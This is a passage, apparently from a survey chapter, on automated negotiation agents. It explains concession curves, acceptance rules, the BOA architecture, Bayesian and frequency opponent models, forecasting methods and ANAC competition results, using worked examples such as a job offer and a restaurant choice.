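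Taking rejections into account changes the best concession curve. If the buyer has one fixed limit and the seller can make two offers, the best prices are $283,333 and $266,667, with an expected utility of 0.33. The original rule's prices, $281,250 and $275,000, give 0.30. For this kind of buyer, equal steps are best for any number of offers, so the optimal concession is linear.

When a negotiation covers several issues, rather than only the price of a house, the agent has to choose which offers to make as well as their order. In *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues assume that the agent has an estimate of how likely the opponent is to accept each possible offer. They prove that the agent should make whichever offers it selects in decreasing order of its own utility. The order matters only when the opponent would accept more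 than one of these offers, because the agent then wants the best of them to come first.

The Greedy Concession Algorithm builds its list of offers one at a time, always adding the offer that raises the expected result most. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) illustrates this with Bo, who has to agree on a restaurant with a friend.

| Restaurant | Bo's utility | Chance the friend accepts | Expected utility as the only proposal | The same with a fallback worth 0.2 |
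|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo can make only one proposal and has nothing to fall back on, fast food is best. If Bo has time for two, the algorithm adds sushi and puts it first, which raises the expected utility to 0.40. In the last column, Bo can make one proposal but has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2. Sushi is then the best choice, because Bo loses less if it is rejected. Florijn and colleagues extend the algorithm to find the best sequence for an agent with a fallback. They suggest that other simultaneous negotiations could also serve as a fallback, which would give the idea behind resource-dependent tactics a firmer basis.

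Baarslag and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm against ANAC winners in four domains. In the largest, with 1,600 possible deals and 15 rounds, it averaged 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the others. In the smallest, with 27 deals, one rival matched it at 0.88. But only the greedy agent had the opponent's true acceptance probabilities, so its high scores are unsurprising. The opponent never reacted to the offers it received. The test shows how much a good plan helps an agent that already has accurate beliefs, which real agents rarely have.

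### Why the best curve depends on the opponent

Suppose two sides divide a pie of size 1. Each starts by demanding all of it and lowers its demand towards 0.3. They settle as soon as their demands add up to 1. The discount factor is 0.424, the harshest in the 2011 ANAC final. The table shows the agent's discounted utility with each of the three earlier curves, including its utility against a hardliner that demands 0.65 throughout.

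| Agent's curve | Against a hardliner | Against Boulware | Against linear | Against a Conceder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (e = 0.2) | 0.15 | **0.22** | **0.29** | 0.33 |
| Linear (e = 1) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Conceder (e = 5) | **0.19** | 0.15 | 0.24 | **0.43** |

Against a hardliner, the agent gets 0.35 before the discount whichever curve it uses, so it should settle early. Against a Conceder, holding out gets a larger share, but the discount for the delay outweighs the gain. Against Boulware and linear opponents, the larger share is worth the wait. The agent doesn't know at the start which of these opponents it faces.

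Without a discount, the Boulware curve would be best or tied for best in every column. *AAPPeC* (2015), which describes a system for trading personal data, cites a similar result proved by Bo and colleagues. If the deal doesn't lose value over time, an agent limited to time-dependent tactics does best to wait until the deadline, whatever its partner does. But if both sides wait, the deal depends on the last exchange, and one slow reply could prevent it. An opponent that plays tit-for-tat will also concede little if the agent concedes little.

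The best response also depends on the agent's aim. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a tournament agent that lowers its minimum utility from 0.5 to 0.3 late in the negotiation if its opponent looks like a Boulware agent, but not if it looks like a hardliner. Hardliners do well only by exploiting agents that concede, so a failed negotiation hurts their ranking more than ChargingBoul's. A user who needs one particular deal gains nothing from lowering an opponent's ranking, and would rather accept a hardliner's offer worth 0.35 than get the reservation value of 0.3 for no deal.

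An agent can also try to learn how its opponent concedes as the negotiation proceeds. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Williams and colleagues that predicts the opponent's future offers from its past ones, calculates the best time to reach a deal, and sets the agent's concession rate to match. The method needs many exchanges to learn from, so it helps little in a negotiation with only a few offers.

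## When should an agent accept, and which of its parts matters most?

An agent can concede at a sensible pace and still do badly because it accepts at the wrong moment. Agent Smith finished last of seven in the 2010 competition because of a mistake in the code that decided when to accept, as Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker report in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (2013). In deciding whether to accept, the top three agents considered both the time and the utility of the offer, while the next three considered only utility.

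A tournament score doesn't show which part of an agent caused its result. An agent might estimate its opponent's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes too fast. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues therefore split agents into a bidding strategy that picks the next offer, an opponent model that estimates what offers are worth to the other side, and an acceptance condition that decides whether to accept the opponent's current offer. They call this the BOA architecture.

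### One turn through the three parts

Suppose the employer in the job example offers a low salary with half remote work, a package worth 0.3 to the candidate. The candidate's agent first records the offer and updates its opponent model. Because the employer has kept asking for low salaries, the agent estimates that the employer cares mostly about money.

The bidding strategy then sets a range for the agent's own utility, say 0.6 to 0.7. Two of the nine deals fall within it: a low salary with full remote work, and a high salary with half remote work. The opponent model estimates that the first is worth much more to the employer, so the bidding strategy chooses it.

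The acceptance condition then compares the employer's offer with the planned counteroffer. Since 0.3 is less than 0.6, the agent rejects the offer and sends the counteroffer. Deciding last wastes some computing time whenever the agent accepts, but it lets the agent compare the offer with what it would otherwise propose.

### Four ways to decide

Baarslag and colleagues surveyed the acceptance rules in existing agents and added a combined rule of their own. The table applies each type of rule to the same late offer. With 1% of the time left, the employer offers a middle salary with half remote work, worth 0.5 to the candidate. The candidate's agent is about to propose a middle salary with full remote work, worth 0.8. In the 1% of the time just before this offer, the employer made two others, worth 0.2 and 0.3. Much earlier, it made one worth 0.6.

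| Rule | The agent accepts if | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.7 | the offer is worth at least 0.7 | 0.5 < 0.7 | reject |
| Next offer | the offer is worth at least as much as its own next offer | 0.5 < 0.8 | reject |
| Late acceptance from t = 0.95 | the time is 0.95 or later | 0.99 > 0.95 | accept |
| Combined, from t = 0.98 | the next-offer rule is met, or it is late and the offer is at least as good as any recent one | 0.5 > 0.3 | accept |

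The late-acceptance rule would also have accepted the offer worth 0.2, although the candidate's reservation value is 0.3. The combined rule is more selective. It looks back over a period as long as the time left and uses the offers received then to estimate what offers are likely to follow. In a three-minute negotiation with 1% to go, that period is the previous 1.8 seconds.

Baarslag and colleagues also tested two variants of the combined rule. One compares the offer with the average of recent offers, an easier standard. The other compares it with the best offer received so far, so the candidate's agent would reject 0.5 because it once received 0.6.

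The next-offer rule has a more general form, in which the agent accepts if

α × U(received offer) + β ≥ U(own next offer)

This is the rule in the table when α = 1 and β = 0. Higher values make the agent more willing to accept. With α = 1.02 and β = 0.04, for example, the employer's offer counts as 0.55, which is still too low. Some agents compare the opponent's offer with their own previous offer instead of their next one. Others accept when any of several rules is met.

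### Which rule did best?

To compare the rules, Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance conditions from the seven agents in the 2010 competition. They tested 102 rules, counting different settings of a rule separately. They gave each rule to three of the best agents, Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, which then negotiated with all seven. They ran 2,520 negotiations for each rule in four domains, with between 27 and 1,600 possible deals. There was no discount, and a failed negotiation scored zero.

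| Rule | Average utility | Agreement rate | Average utility of deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Late acceptance from t = 0.95 | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| Next offer (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| Next offer (α = 1.02, β = 0.04) | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Combined, best recent offer, from t = 0.98 | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

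The combined rule got about 12% more utility than the plain next-offer rule. Its deals were worse on average, but it almost never failed to reach one. It also beat the agents' original acceptance conditions, which averaged a utility of 0.737. The variant that held out for the best offer ever received did no better than the original conditions, because it missed more deals.

The best fixed threshold overall was 0.55, but the best level varied by domain, from about 0.6 for a negotiation over bicycle parts to between 0.7 and 0.8 for one over groceries. The next-offer rule avoids this problem because its standard falls as the agent concedes. However, it fails when the bidding strategy doesn't concede enough before the deadline, so accepting slightly worse offers helped.

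The design favoured rules that accept readily. The opponents had lost their acceptance conditions too, so a deal was possible only if the tested agent accepted. In the job example, rejecting the late offer is less risky if the employer might still agree to the candidate's counteroffer. There was also no discount, so waiting did not reduce the value of a deal. With a discount and a reservation value, an agent may even do best to walk away early, before its fallback loses value.

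### Acceptance as an optimal stopping problem

An agent that could predict the remaining offers would know how good the current one has to be to accept it. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) treats acceptance as an optimal stopping problem, in which offers arrive one at a time and the agent must accept each one or give it up without knowing what comes next.

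Let vⱼ be the utility the agent can expect if it rejects the current offer with *j* more to come. The agent should accept any offer worth at least vⱼ. If there are no more offers and no fallback, v₀ = 0. Otherwise,

vⱼ = E[max(X, vⱼ₋₁)]

where X is the utility of the next offer and E stands for the expected value. The agent will take the next offer if it is better than waiting again, so each cut-off depends on the one after it.

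Suppose that offers are equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 1. With one more offer to come, the agent can expect 0.5. With two to come, there is a 50% chance that the next is worth more than 0.5, in which case it averages 0.75. Otherwise the agent waits for the last offer and expects 0.5. The cut-off is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. It rises to 0.695 with three offers to come, 0.861 with ten and 0.981 with a hundred.

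In the job example, seven of the nine deals are worth at least 0.3 to the employer. If the employer offers one of these seven at random each time, and the candidate has its usual fallback of 0.3, the candidate's cut-off is 0.46 with one offer to come and 0.53 with two. The candidate should therefore accept the late offer of 0.5 if only one more will follow, but reject it if two will.

When real opponents don't know an agent's preferences, their offers can look random to the agent even though they aren't. In the 2011 competition, only 25% of moves gave the receiver a better offer than the previous one.

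Baarslag and Hindriks tested their rule in the division of a pie, against an opponent that proposed random splits. The agent got 86% of the pie on average with 10 rounds and 98% with 100, more than any of the ANAC agents from 2010 and 2011. It had to win this test because it knew how the offers were distributed, and no rule can do better with that knowledge. The comparison with a fixed threshold is more informative. Optimal stopping improves on the best threshold most when few offers remain. With two offers it gives 0.625, compared with 0.593 for the threshold, and with a hundred it gives 0.981, compared with 0.969.

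In a harder test, the opponents conceded over time and the agent had to forecast their offers. It used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts future values and a margin of error. The forecasts were too optimistic because the method received only the best offer from each period. Baarslag and Hindriks got better results with a cruder assumption, that an offer could fall anywhere between zero and the forecast maximum. The agent then did significantly better than all others without perfect forecasts, though the differences were small. Again, the opponents could not accept offers and did not react to them.

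### Taking agents apart

To find out how much the parts matter in complete agents, Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt 21 agents from the 2010, 2011 and 2012 competitions in the BOA architecture. They fixed the random choices and limited negotiations by rounds instead of clock time to check that the rebuilt agents behaved like the originals. All but two made the same moves as the originals. The exceptions, AgentLG and AgentMR, originally decided whether to accept before preparing a counteroffer. In real-time tournaments, rebuilding changed an agent's average utility by at most 0.015.

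The researchers then took the bidding strategies of 19 agents and looked for a better opponent model and acceptance condition for each, choosing from three opponent models and 15 acceptance conditions. The agents negotiated with the eight finalists of 2012 in up to six domains, without discounts or reservation values, and with a limit of 3,000 rounds.

Testing every combination separately would have taken too long. But two agents that differ only in their acceptance conditions make the same offers until one accepts, so the researchers could run all 15 conditions during a single negotiation and record when each would have accepted. They could not do this with opponent models or bidding strategies, because these change the offers and so may change the opponent's replies.

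New parts improved 16 of the 19 agents. The table shows some results for the 12 agents that could run in all six domains.

| Agent | Gain in average utility | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.190 | 12 | 4 |
| Nozomi | 0.160 | 11 | 4 |
| HardHeaded | 0.134 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent K | 0.047 | 6 | 4 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.036 | 10 | 7 |
| Gahboninho | 0.006 | 2 | 2 |
| CUHKAgent | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

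Half of the 12 agents gained less than 0.04. The best agents had little to gain, probably because their acceptance conditions already suited their bidding strategies. The researchers picked the best of up to 45 combinations for each agent and reported no test of those combinations in new domains, so luck may account for some of the smaller gains.

Most of the improvement came from changing the acceptance condition. Optimal stopping was the best condition for 12 of the 16 improved agents, while the choice among the three opponent models made little difference. BRAMAgent's opponent model could not be replaced, so its gain of 0.036 came from the acceptance condition alone. But all three models were the best of their kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an agent would lose with a poor model.

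The results don't show how much each part contributes to the score, because the researchers kept each agent's bidding strategy and usually changed the other two parts together. Bidding clearly still matters, since the 12 improved agents ranked anywhere from first to seventh even though they could use the same acceptance conditions. The experiment shows that acceptance was the easiest part to improve in these agents, but it doesn't show that acceptance matters most.

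The architecture also lets designers work on one part at a time. The Fawkes, an agent built this way, won the 2013 competition. Bakker, Hammond and colleagues (2019) kept the three parts in *RLBOA* and used reinforcement learning for the bidding strategy. Their agent learned from experience which concessions worked, and they report that this knowledge carried over to other opponents and domains.

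### What separation misses

Some agents cannot be fully separated into parts. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, shares so many variables between bidding and acceptance that the researchers could not use its acceptance condition in other agents. They left ValueModelAgent out altogether because its parts depended too much on each other. Gahboninho and BRAMAgent evaluate offers by similarity and never estimate the opponent's utility, so the researchers had to treat their opponent models as part of the bidding strategy. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about agents whose success depends on how their parts work together.

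Even the next-offer rule is only partly separate from the bidding strategy. NegMAS's *ACNext* is a replaceable acceptance rule that takes the bidding strategy as an input. If the candidate's agent planned to ask for 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same rule would accept the employer's late offer. *ChargingBoul* describes an agent that uses this rule and lowers its minimum demand from 0.5 to 0.4 when its opponent conceded readily in their last negotiation. The agent's opponent model therefore affects its bids, and so which offers it accepts.

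ChargingBoul also weakens optimal stopping's assumption that a rejected offer is gone. If its next offer would be worth less to it than one it has already rejected, it proposes the best rejected offer instead. The other side may still agree, since it proposed that deal itself. ChargingBoul therefore risks less by rejecting an offer than the stopping calculation assumes, so it can wait longer before accepting.

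The calculation also treats future offers as independent of the agent's own, but an employer playing tit-for-tat will improve its offers only if the candidate does. A candidate that switches to a tougher bidding strategy must therefore expect worse offers, so it must lower its cut-off. Bidding also depends on the other side's acceptance rule. The house seller's prices in the previous section suit a buyer who takes any price up to a limit, but a buyer who waits for the last offer would reject all the earlier ones.

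## How can an agent infer what its opponent wants?

An agent needs to estimate its opponent's preferences to choose among offers that are equally good for itself. To decide how long to hold out, it needs a separate estimate of how the opponent will behave. For example, a job candidate's agent might know that the employer cares mostly about money without knowing whether the employer will raise its salary offer.

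An agent bases both estimates on the opponent's offers. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, trace the first opponent models to about 1997. They point out that people may exchange as few as ten offers in a negotiation, while programs can exchange thousands in under a minute. An agent with only ten offers to learn from has to rely on strong assumptions about its opponent, while one with thousands can learn a lot just by counting.

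### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the opponent's preferences and revises those probabilities after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, designed one for negotiations of about 5 to 30 moves. Its hypotheses for each issue are that the opponent's utility rises steadily across the values, falls steadily, or peaks somewhere in between. It also has a hypothesis for every possible ranking of the issues by importance, and it converts the ranks into weights. With two issues, the more important one gets a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3.

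The probability of a hypothesis *h* after a new offer follows from Bayes' rule:

P(h | offer) = P(h) × P(offer | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(offer | h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. To use the rule, the agent needs to know how likely an opponent with preferences *h* was to make this offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its best offer and then gives up about 0.05 of its utility each round. Offer number *t*, counting from 0, should therefore be worth about 1 − 0.05t to the opponent. A hypothesis gains probability if it gives the offer a utility close to this figure:

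P(offer | h) ∝ exp(−(U_h(offer) − (1 − 0.05t))² / 2σ²)

A small σ means that the agent is confident about how the opponent concedes.

Suppose the employer in the job example makes three offers. All have a low salary, while remote work rises from none to half to full. The candidate's agent already knows that the employer wants low salaries and little remote work, but not which matters more. The table uses σ = 0.2.

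| Offer | Expected utility | Utility if salary matters more | Utility if remote work matters more | Probability that salary matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary, no remote work | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Low salary, half remote work | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 70% |
| Low salary, full remote work | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 98% |

The agent learns nothing about the weights from the first offer, because an opponent's best offer is worth 1 to it whatever the weights are. After the third offer, the agent's average estimate of the salary weight is 0.66, close to the true 0.7. With σ = 0.5, the agent would be only 66% sure that salary matters more to the opponent.

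The assumption about concessions can also mislead the agent. Suppose the employer keeps repeating its opening offer of a low salary with no remote work. The model assumes that each offer is worth less to the employer than the last, so the agent starts to favour hypotheses in which the employer dislikes part of its own offer. In one of these, the employer cares mostly about salary but likes remote work, so the offer is worth only 0.67 to it. On the eighth identical offer, this hypothesis becomes more likely than the correct one, whatever the value of σ.

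The number of hypotheses also grows quickly, since *n* issues with *m* possible shapes each give n! × mⁿ. With five shapes per issue, five issues give 375,000 hypotheses and ten give about 35 trillion. Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable version estimates each weight and each shape separately, using its current averages for everything else. If weights run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each issue has 11 possible weights and five shapes, so ten issues need only 160 hypotheses.

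In one test, the full Bayesian model played a dealer negotiating with a buyer over four issues, with 810,000 possible deals. The dealer scored 0.83 and the buyer 0.76. When the dealer used the similarity rule of Faratin and colleagues instead, it scored 0.78 and the buyer 0.77. A dealer that ignored the buyer's preferences scored 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. In a domain with ten issues, the scalable version of the model stayed about as close to the Pareto frontier as the similarity rule, but without prior knowledge of the domain it made some large unfortunate steps. These tests compared deals, so they don't show how closely the learned preferences matched the real ones.

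### Frequency models

A frequency model treats the values an opponent often offers as preferred and the issues it rarely changes as important. The model needs no assumption about the size of each concession.

A simple version can start with a weight of 0.5 for salary and 0.5 for remote work. Whenever an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, the agent adds 0.1 to its weight, and at the end it rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each value's score is the number of times the opponent has offered it, divided by the count for the most frequent value of that issue. The employer's three offers then give these estimates:

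| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of salary | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Weight of remote work | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Scores for low, middle and high salary | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Scores for no, half and full remote work | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The model correctly infers that salary matters more and that the employer prefers a low one. It gives middle and high salaries the same score because the employer has offered neither. It also scores all three levels of remote work equally, since each appeared once. The order of the offers suggests that the employer prefers no remote work, and some models use that order by treating the first offer as the opponent's favourite.

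The candidate also can't infer the employer's reservation value from the offers alone, because the employer could make the same three offers whether that value was 0.3 or 0.7. Even the inference about salary could be wrong. For the employer who wants staff in the office, these offers are worth 1, 0.65 and 0.3. It might still concede this steeply because it is in a hurry, believes the candidate wants remote work, or wants to mislead the candidate's model.

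Still, a rough estimate can be enough to choose an offer. In the previous section, the candidate's agent had to choose between a low salary with full remote work and a high salary with half remote work. The frequency model estimates their value to the employer at 1 and 0.42. The true values are 0.70 and 0.15, which rank the offers in the same order, so the agent makes the right choice.

Counting works less well for a continuous issue such as price, because the opponent may never repeat an exact value and the designer has to decide how close two prices must be to count as the same. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor chose Bayesian learning for this reason in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019). They also consider its assumption that concessions are roughly constant fairly weak compared with the assumptions of other methods.

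### Measuring accuracy

A researcher who knows the opponent's real utility function can check an estimate against it. One measure is the average error over all possible deals. In the job example, the average error is 0.18 for the frequency model and 0.02 for the Bayesian model, although the Bayesian model was given the shapes in advance.

Rank correlation checks only whether the model puts the deals in the right order. If *d* is the difference between a deal's true and estimated rank, and there are *N* deals without ties, then:

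ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order is exactly right, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. The Bayesian estimate swaps two pairs of neighbouring deals, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.97. The frequency model produces many ties, so we give tied deals their average rank and compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is 0.82.

An agent that only picks the opponent's favourite from a set of offers needs just the correct ranking, but one that looks for the Nash point also needs good estimates of the utilities. Neither measure shows whether an error affects the agent's choices. For example, the Bayesian estimate wrongly ranks a middle salary without remote work above a low salary with full remote work. But these offers are worth 0.2 and 0.6 to the candidate, so the candidate's agent would rarely have to choose between them.

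### How much is a better model worth?

Another way to judge opponent models is to give them to the same agent and compare the deals it gets. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues did this with six models, most of them from ANAC agents, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. The agent conceded according to the time elapsed, at one of four speeds, and used its model only to choose among offers that were worth about the same to it. It faced eight opponents in seven domains. For comparison, the researchers also ran it with no model and with the opponent's true preferences.

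The experiment had two versions, one with a three-minute deadline and one with a limit on rounds, so that computing time didn't matter in the second. Without an opponent model, the agent averaged 0.713 in the timed negotiations and 0.705 in the round-limited ones. The table shows how much each model added.

| Model | Type | Gain with a time limit | Gain with a round limit | Average rounds with a time limit |
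|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | – | 0.016 | 0.019 | 7,220 |
| HardHeaded | Frequency | 0.014 | 0.015 | 7,218 |
| Agent X | Frequency | 0.013 | 0.014 | 7,231 |
| N.A.S.H. | Frequency | 0.013 | 0.014 | 7,198 |
| IAMhaggler | Bayesian | 0.005 | 0.006 | 7,004 |
| Smith | Frequency | 0.003 | 0.015 | 4,745 |
| Scalable Bayesian | Bayesian | −0.005 | 0.007 | 4,836 |

Even perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised the agent's utility by only about 2%. HardHeaded's simple counting achieved more than four-fifths of that gain, which left little for a more accurate model to add. This helps to explain why the choice among three good models made so little difference in the BOA experiments. (MiCRO later raised further doubts by competing with top agents without any opponent model.)

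The gain from perfect knowledge varied widely among the eight opponents. Two of them, Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler, account for about 84% of the total, while the gain against HardHeaded was only 0.0015. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that HardHeaded's own model already led it to make efficient offers, so the other side had little room to improve on them. Results also varied by domain. The gain was 0.041 in the largest domain, which had 188,160 possible deals, but opponent modelling made no significant difference in three small domains.

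Slow models leave the agent time for fewer offers. With the Smith or scalable Bayesian model, it completed about 35% fewer rounds than without a model. Smith was the best of the six models when computing time didn't count, but under the three-minute limit it lost most of its advantage, and the scalable Bayesian model went from a small gain to a small loss.

Speed doesn't explain the whole difference, because the four frequency models also beat both Bayesian ones when negotiations were limited by rounds rather than time. Baarslag and colleagues attribute this to the Bayesian models' assumption about how opponents concede. One opponent made every possible offer in decreasing order of its own utility. In the timed negotiations against it, the scalable Bayesian model lowered the agent's utility by 0.054, while HardHeaded's model raised it by 0.006. Another opponent, IAMcrazyHaggler, chose its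 offers at random. A frequency model correctly estimated that this opponent valued the offers it made about equally.

These results go against Buron and colleagues' view that the constant-concession assumption is weak, at least for domains with discrete values. But they don't settle which method is better when agents exchange few offers, since these agents exchanged thousands. Baarslag and colleagues left out Hindriks and Tykhonov's full model because it couldn't handle domains with more than 1,000 possible deals. They measured the deals the agents reached, so the gains are only indirect evidence of the opponent models' accuracy.

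### Predicting the next offers

An agent can estimate how far its opponent will concede by fitting a curve to past offers. Suppose a seller opens at £100, asks £99 a quarter of the way to the deadline, and £96 halfway. If the seller is following the time-dependent curve from the 1998 paper, only *e* = 0.5 and a final price of £84 fit these figures. But if it had asked £95 halfway, the predicted final price would be £75. Small differences in early offers can change the forecast a lot, especially for a Boulware opponent, which reveals little until late.

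A curve fitted to past offers can also predict badly because it leaves out the reason for each concession. The employer's three offers were worth 0, 0.3 and 0.6 to the candidate, so a straight line predicts 0.9 for the next. But the employer has no more remote work to give, so its next concession must be on salary, where the smallest step lowers its utility by 0.35, compared with 0.15 for each earlier step. The next offer will therefore probably be worth at most 0.8 to the candidate, and the employer may not go that far. To predict this, the agent needs a model of the employer's preferences.

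Gaussian process regression, which Baarslag and Hindriks used for their acceptance rule, relies on a function called a kernel. The kernel defines how similar any two turns are, usually giving nearby turns a higher similarity. Let **y** be the past offers, K the similarities among their turns, K\* the similarities between those turns and the future one, and K\*\* the future turn's similarity to itself. The forecast and its variance are:

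forecast = K\* K⁻¹ **y**

variance = K\*\* − K\* K⁻¹ K\*ᵀ

If the agent has only one past offer, and a future turn has a similarity of 0.8 to it, the forecast's variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a more distant turn with a similarity of 0.2, the variance is 0.96, so the agent should trust that forecast much less.

The choice of kernel affects how accurate the predictions are. Buron and colleagues tested four kernels on 25 negotiations between finalists from ANAC 2014. The average distance between the predicted and actual offers was 17.8 with the best kernel, the rational quadratic, and 43.3 with the common radial basis function. This comparison doesn't show whether the method beats a simpler forecast, such as repeating the opponent's last offer.

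Their agent uses the forecasts to simulate many possible continuations, drawing the opponent's replies at random from the predicted range. They designed it for suppliers who sell unpaid invoices to a bank for immediate cash. These talks have no fixed deadline, because the supplier may lose interest as soon as a customer pays, so methods that depend on a known deadline don't fit. In their tests, neither a random opponent nor either of two tit-for-tat agents beat it.

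Wavelet methods separate the slow trend in a series of offers from short-term fluctuations. The simplest version averages neighbouring offers in pairs. If four offers are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 to the agent, the pairs average 0.3 and 0.4, and each offer is 0.1 from its pair's average. Extending the trend gives an average of 0.5 for the next pair. Averaging keeps the agent from mistaking the drop from 0.4 to 0.3 for a change in the trend, but it also makes the agent slower to notice a real change.

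### Sorting opponents into types

An agent can classify its opponent and use a prepared response instead of forecasting each offer. After each negotiation, *ChargingBoul*'s agent divides the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers than the earlier one, the agent adds one to an index and repeats the test on the later half. An opponent that keeps repeating its offers until the last few per cent of the negotiation gets a high index, and the agent classifies it as Boulware if the index reaches 5.

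A hardliner that never changes its offer scores 0 because each half contains one distinct offer. A steady conceder that makes a new offer every turn can also score 0, because both halves contain the same number of distinct offers. The agent tells them apart with a second index, which uses the same halving test to check whether the offers keep getting better for the agent. In its next negotiation with a Boulware opponent, the agent adjusts its own curve to concede about as late as the opponent does.

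ChargingBoul came second in the 2022 competition, 0.001 behind the winner. It came first in an unofficial rerun, and still ranked first when the organisers removed the agents' learning mechanisms. The classification may therefore have contributed little to its success.

### Learning which offers the opponent accepts

An agent doesn't need the opponent's whole utility function if it can learn directly which offers the opponent will accept. In *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation*, Li, Mu and Qi (2024) estimate the chance that each offer will succeed and multiply it by the offer's benefit to the agent. This is the same calculation as in the restaurant example, where a single proposal of sushi was worth 0.18 to Bo and a single proposal of fast food was worth 0.27.

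Those estimates may be wrong, and Bo would never correct the sushi estimate by always proposing fast food. If the friend's real chance of accepting sushi were 0.4, proposing it would be worth 0.36, and Bo should do so. Li and colleagues' method therefore balances making the offer that looks best with trying uncertain ones. It also combines experience from different counterparts, which helps because a rejection shows only that the whole offer failed, not which part was the problem. The method assumes that making an offer doesn't change the situation, so it is poorly suited to an opponent playing tit-for-tat, whose next move depends on what the agent just offered.

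### Simulating the opponent with a language model

When negotiators write freely, an agent has to predict messages as well as offers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, start from fictitious play, in which a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. This resembles a frequency model, but exact messages almost never recur, so there is little to count. Liu and colleagues instead have a language model read transcripts of earlier negotiations, summarise the opponent's strategy and simulate the opponent.

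Before each move, the agent drafts five messages based on different strategies. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one and sends the message with the best simulated result. The simulated opponent is instructed to favour the agent when it is unsure how the real opponent would respond. This encourages the agent to try approaches it might otherwise dismiss.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far errors in the simulation can throw off the predicted result. If the simulated and real probabilities of any set of replies differ by at most ε at each of the opponent's turns, the prediction is off by at most the sum of ε over those turns, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. With five turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, that limit is 0.25, which could still be more than the difference in reward between two candidate messages.

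Liu and colleagues tested opponent simulation in repeated price negotiations and resource exchanges, using language models from 2024 and 2025. Giving a model only the history of past negotiations was usually not enough to improve its results. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, their results mostly stayed flat. With three other models, each in four roles, the researchers compared simulation with up to four other ways of using extra computation. Simulation brought the largest average gain in 11 of the 12 cases.

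Some of these leads were tiny. For Claude Sonnet 4 as a seller, simulation gained 2.80 and the next-best method 2.78, with margins of error of about 2. For Qwen3 as a buyer, the lead was much clearer. Simulation gained 10.0, compared with 4.1 for a method that scored the candidate messages without simulating replies. The agents also drafted more varied messages than ordinary sampling produces, so better prediction isn't the only possible reason for the gains.

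To test the predictions separately, Liu and colleagues checked whether the message that did best against the simulated opponent also did best against the real one. It did so more often as the history grew. Unlike an average error over all deals, this check measures accuracy where it affects the agent's decision. In the resource exchange, the two sides' combined reward was highest when both used the method.

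## Which strategies won, and could opponents exploit them?

The early ANAC winners combined a simple rule for conceding with an estimate of what the opponent wanted or would offer. Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won in 2010. Baarslag and colleagues explain that it used the average and spread of its opponent's past offers to estimate E, the best offer it could still expect. Its target utility at time *t* was:

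target = 1 − (1 − E)t^α

The constant α controls how long the agent waits before conceding. With α = 3 and 10% of the time left, Agent K demands 0.71 if it estimates that the best offer it can get is worth 0.6, but only 0.49 if that estimate is 0.3. An opponent can therefore get better terms from Agent K by making low offers.

HardHeaded, the 2011 winner, conceded along a curve that its designers had tuned on sample domains before the competition and that did not change with the opponent's behaviour. When several offers were worth about the same to it, it used its frequency model to pick the one the opponent would probably like most. In domains with a discount, it began as a Boulware agent and switched to conceding quickly at a time that depended on the discount factor.

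CUHKAgent won in 2012. NegMAS, which includes Python versions of several past agents, describes it as a slow, time-dependent conceder with a frequency model. The original may have been more complicated, since NegMAS's version of another agent, HardHeaded, leaves out that agent's switch to quick concessions. The Fawkes, built on the BOA architecture, won in 2013.

Agent K also entered the 2011 competition with the same strategy. It came fourth, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of the next three agents.

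### What separated the 2011 finalists?

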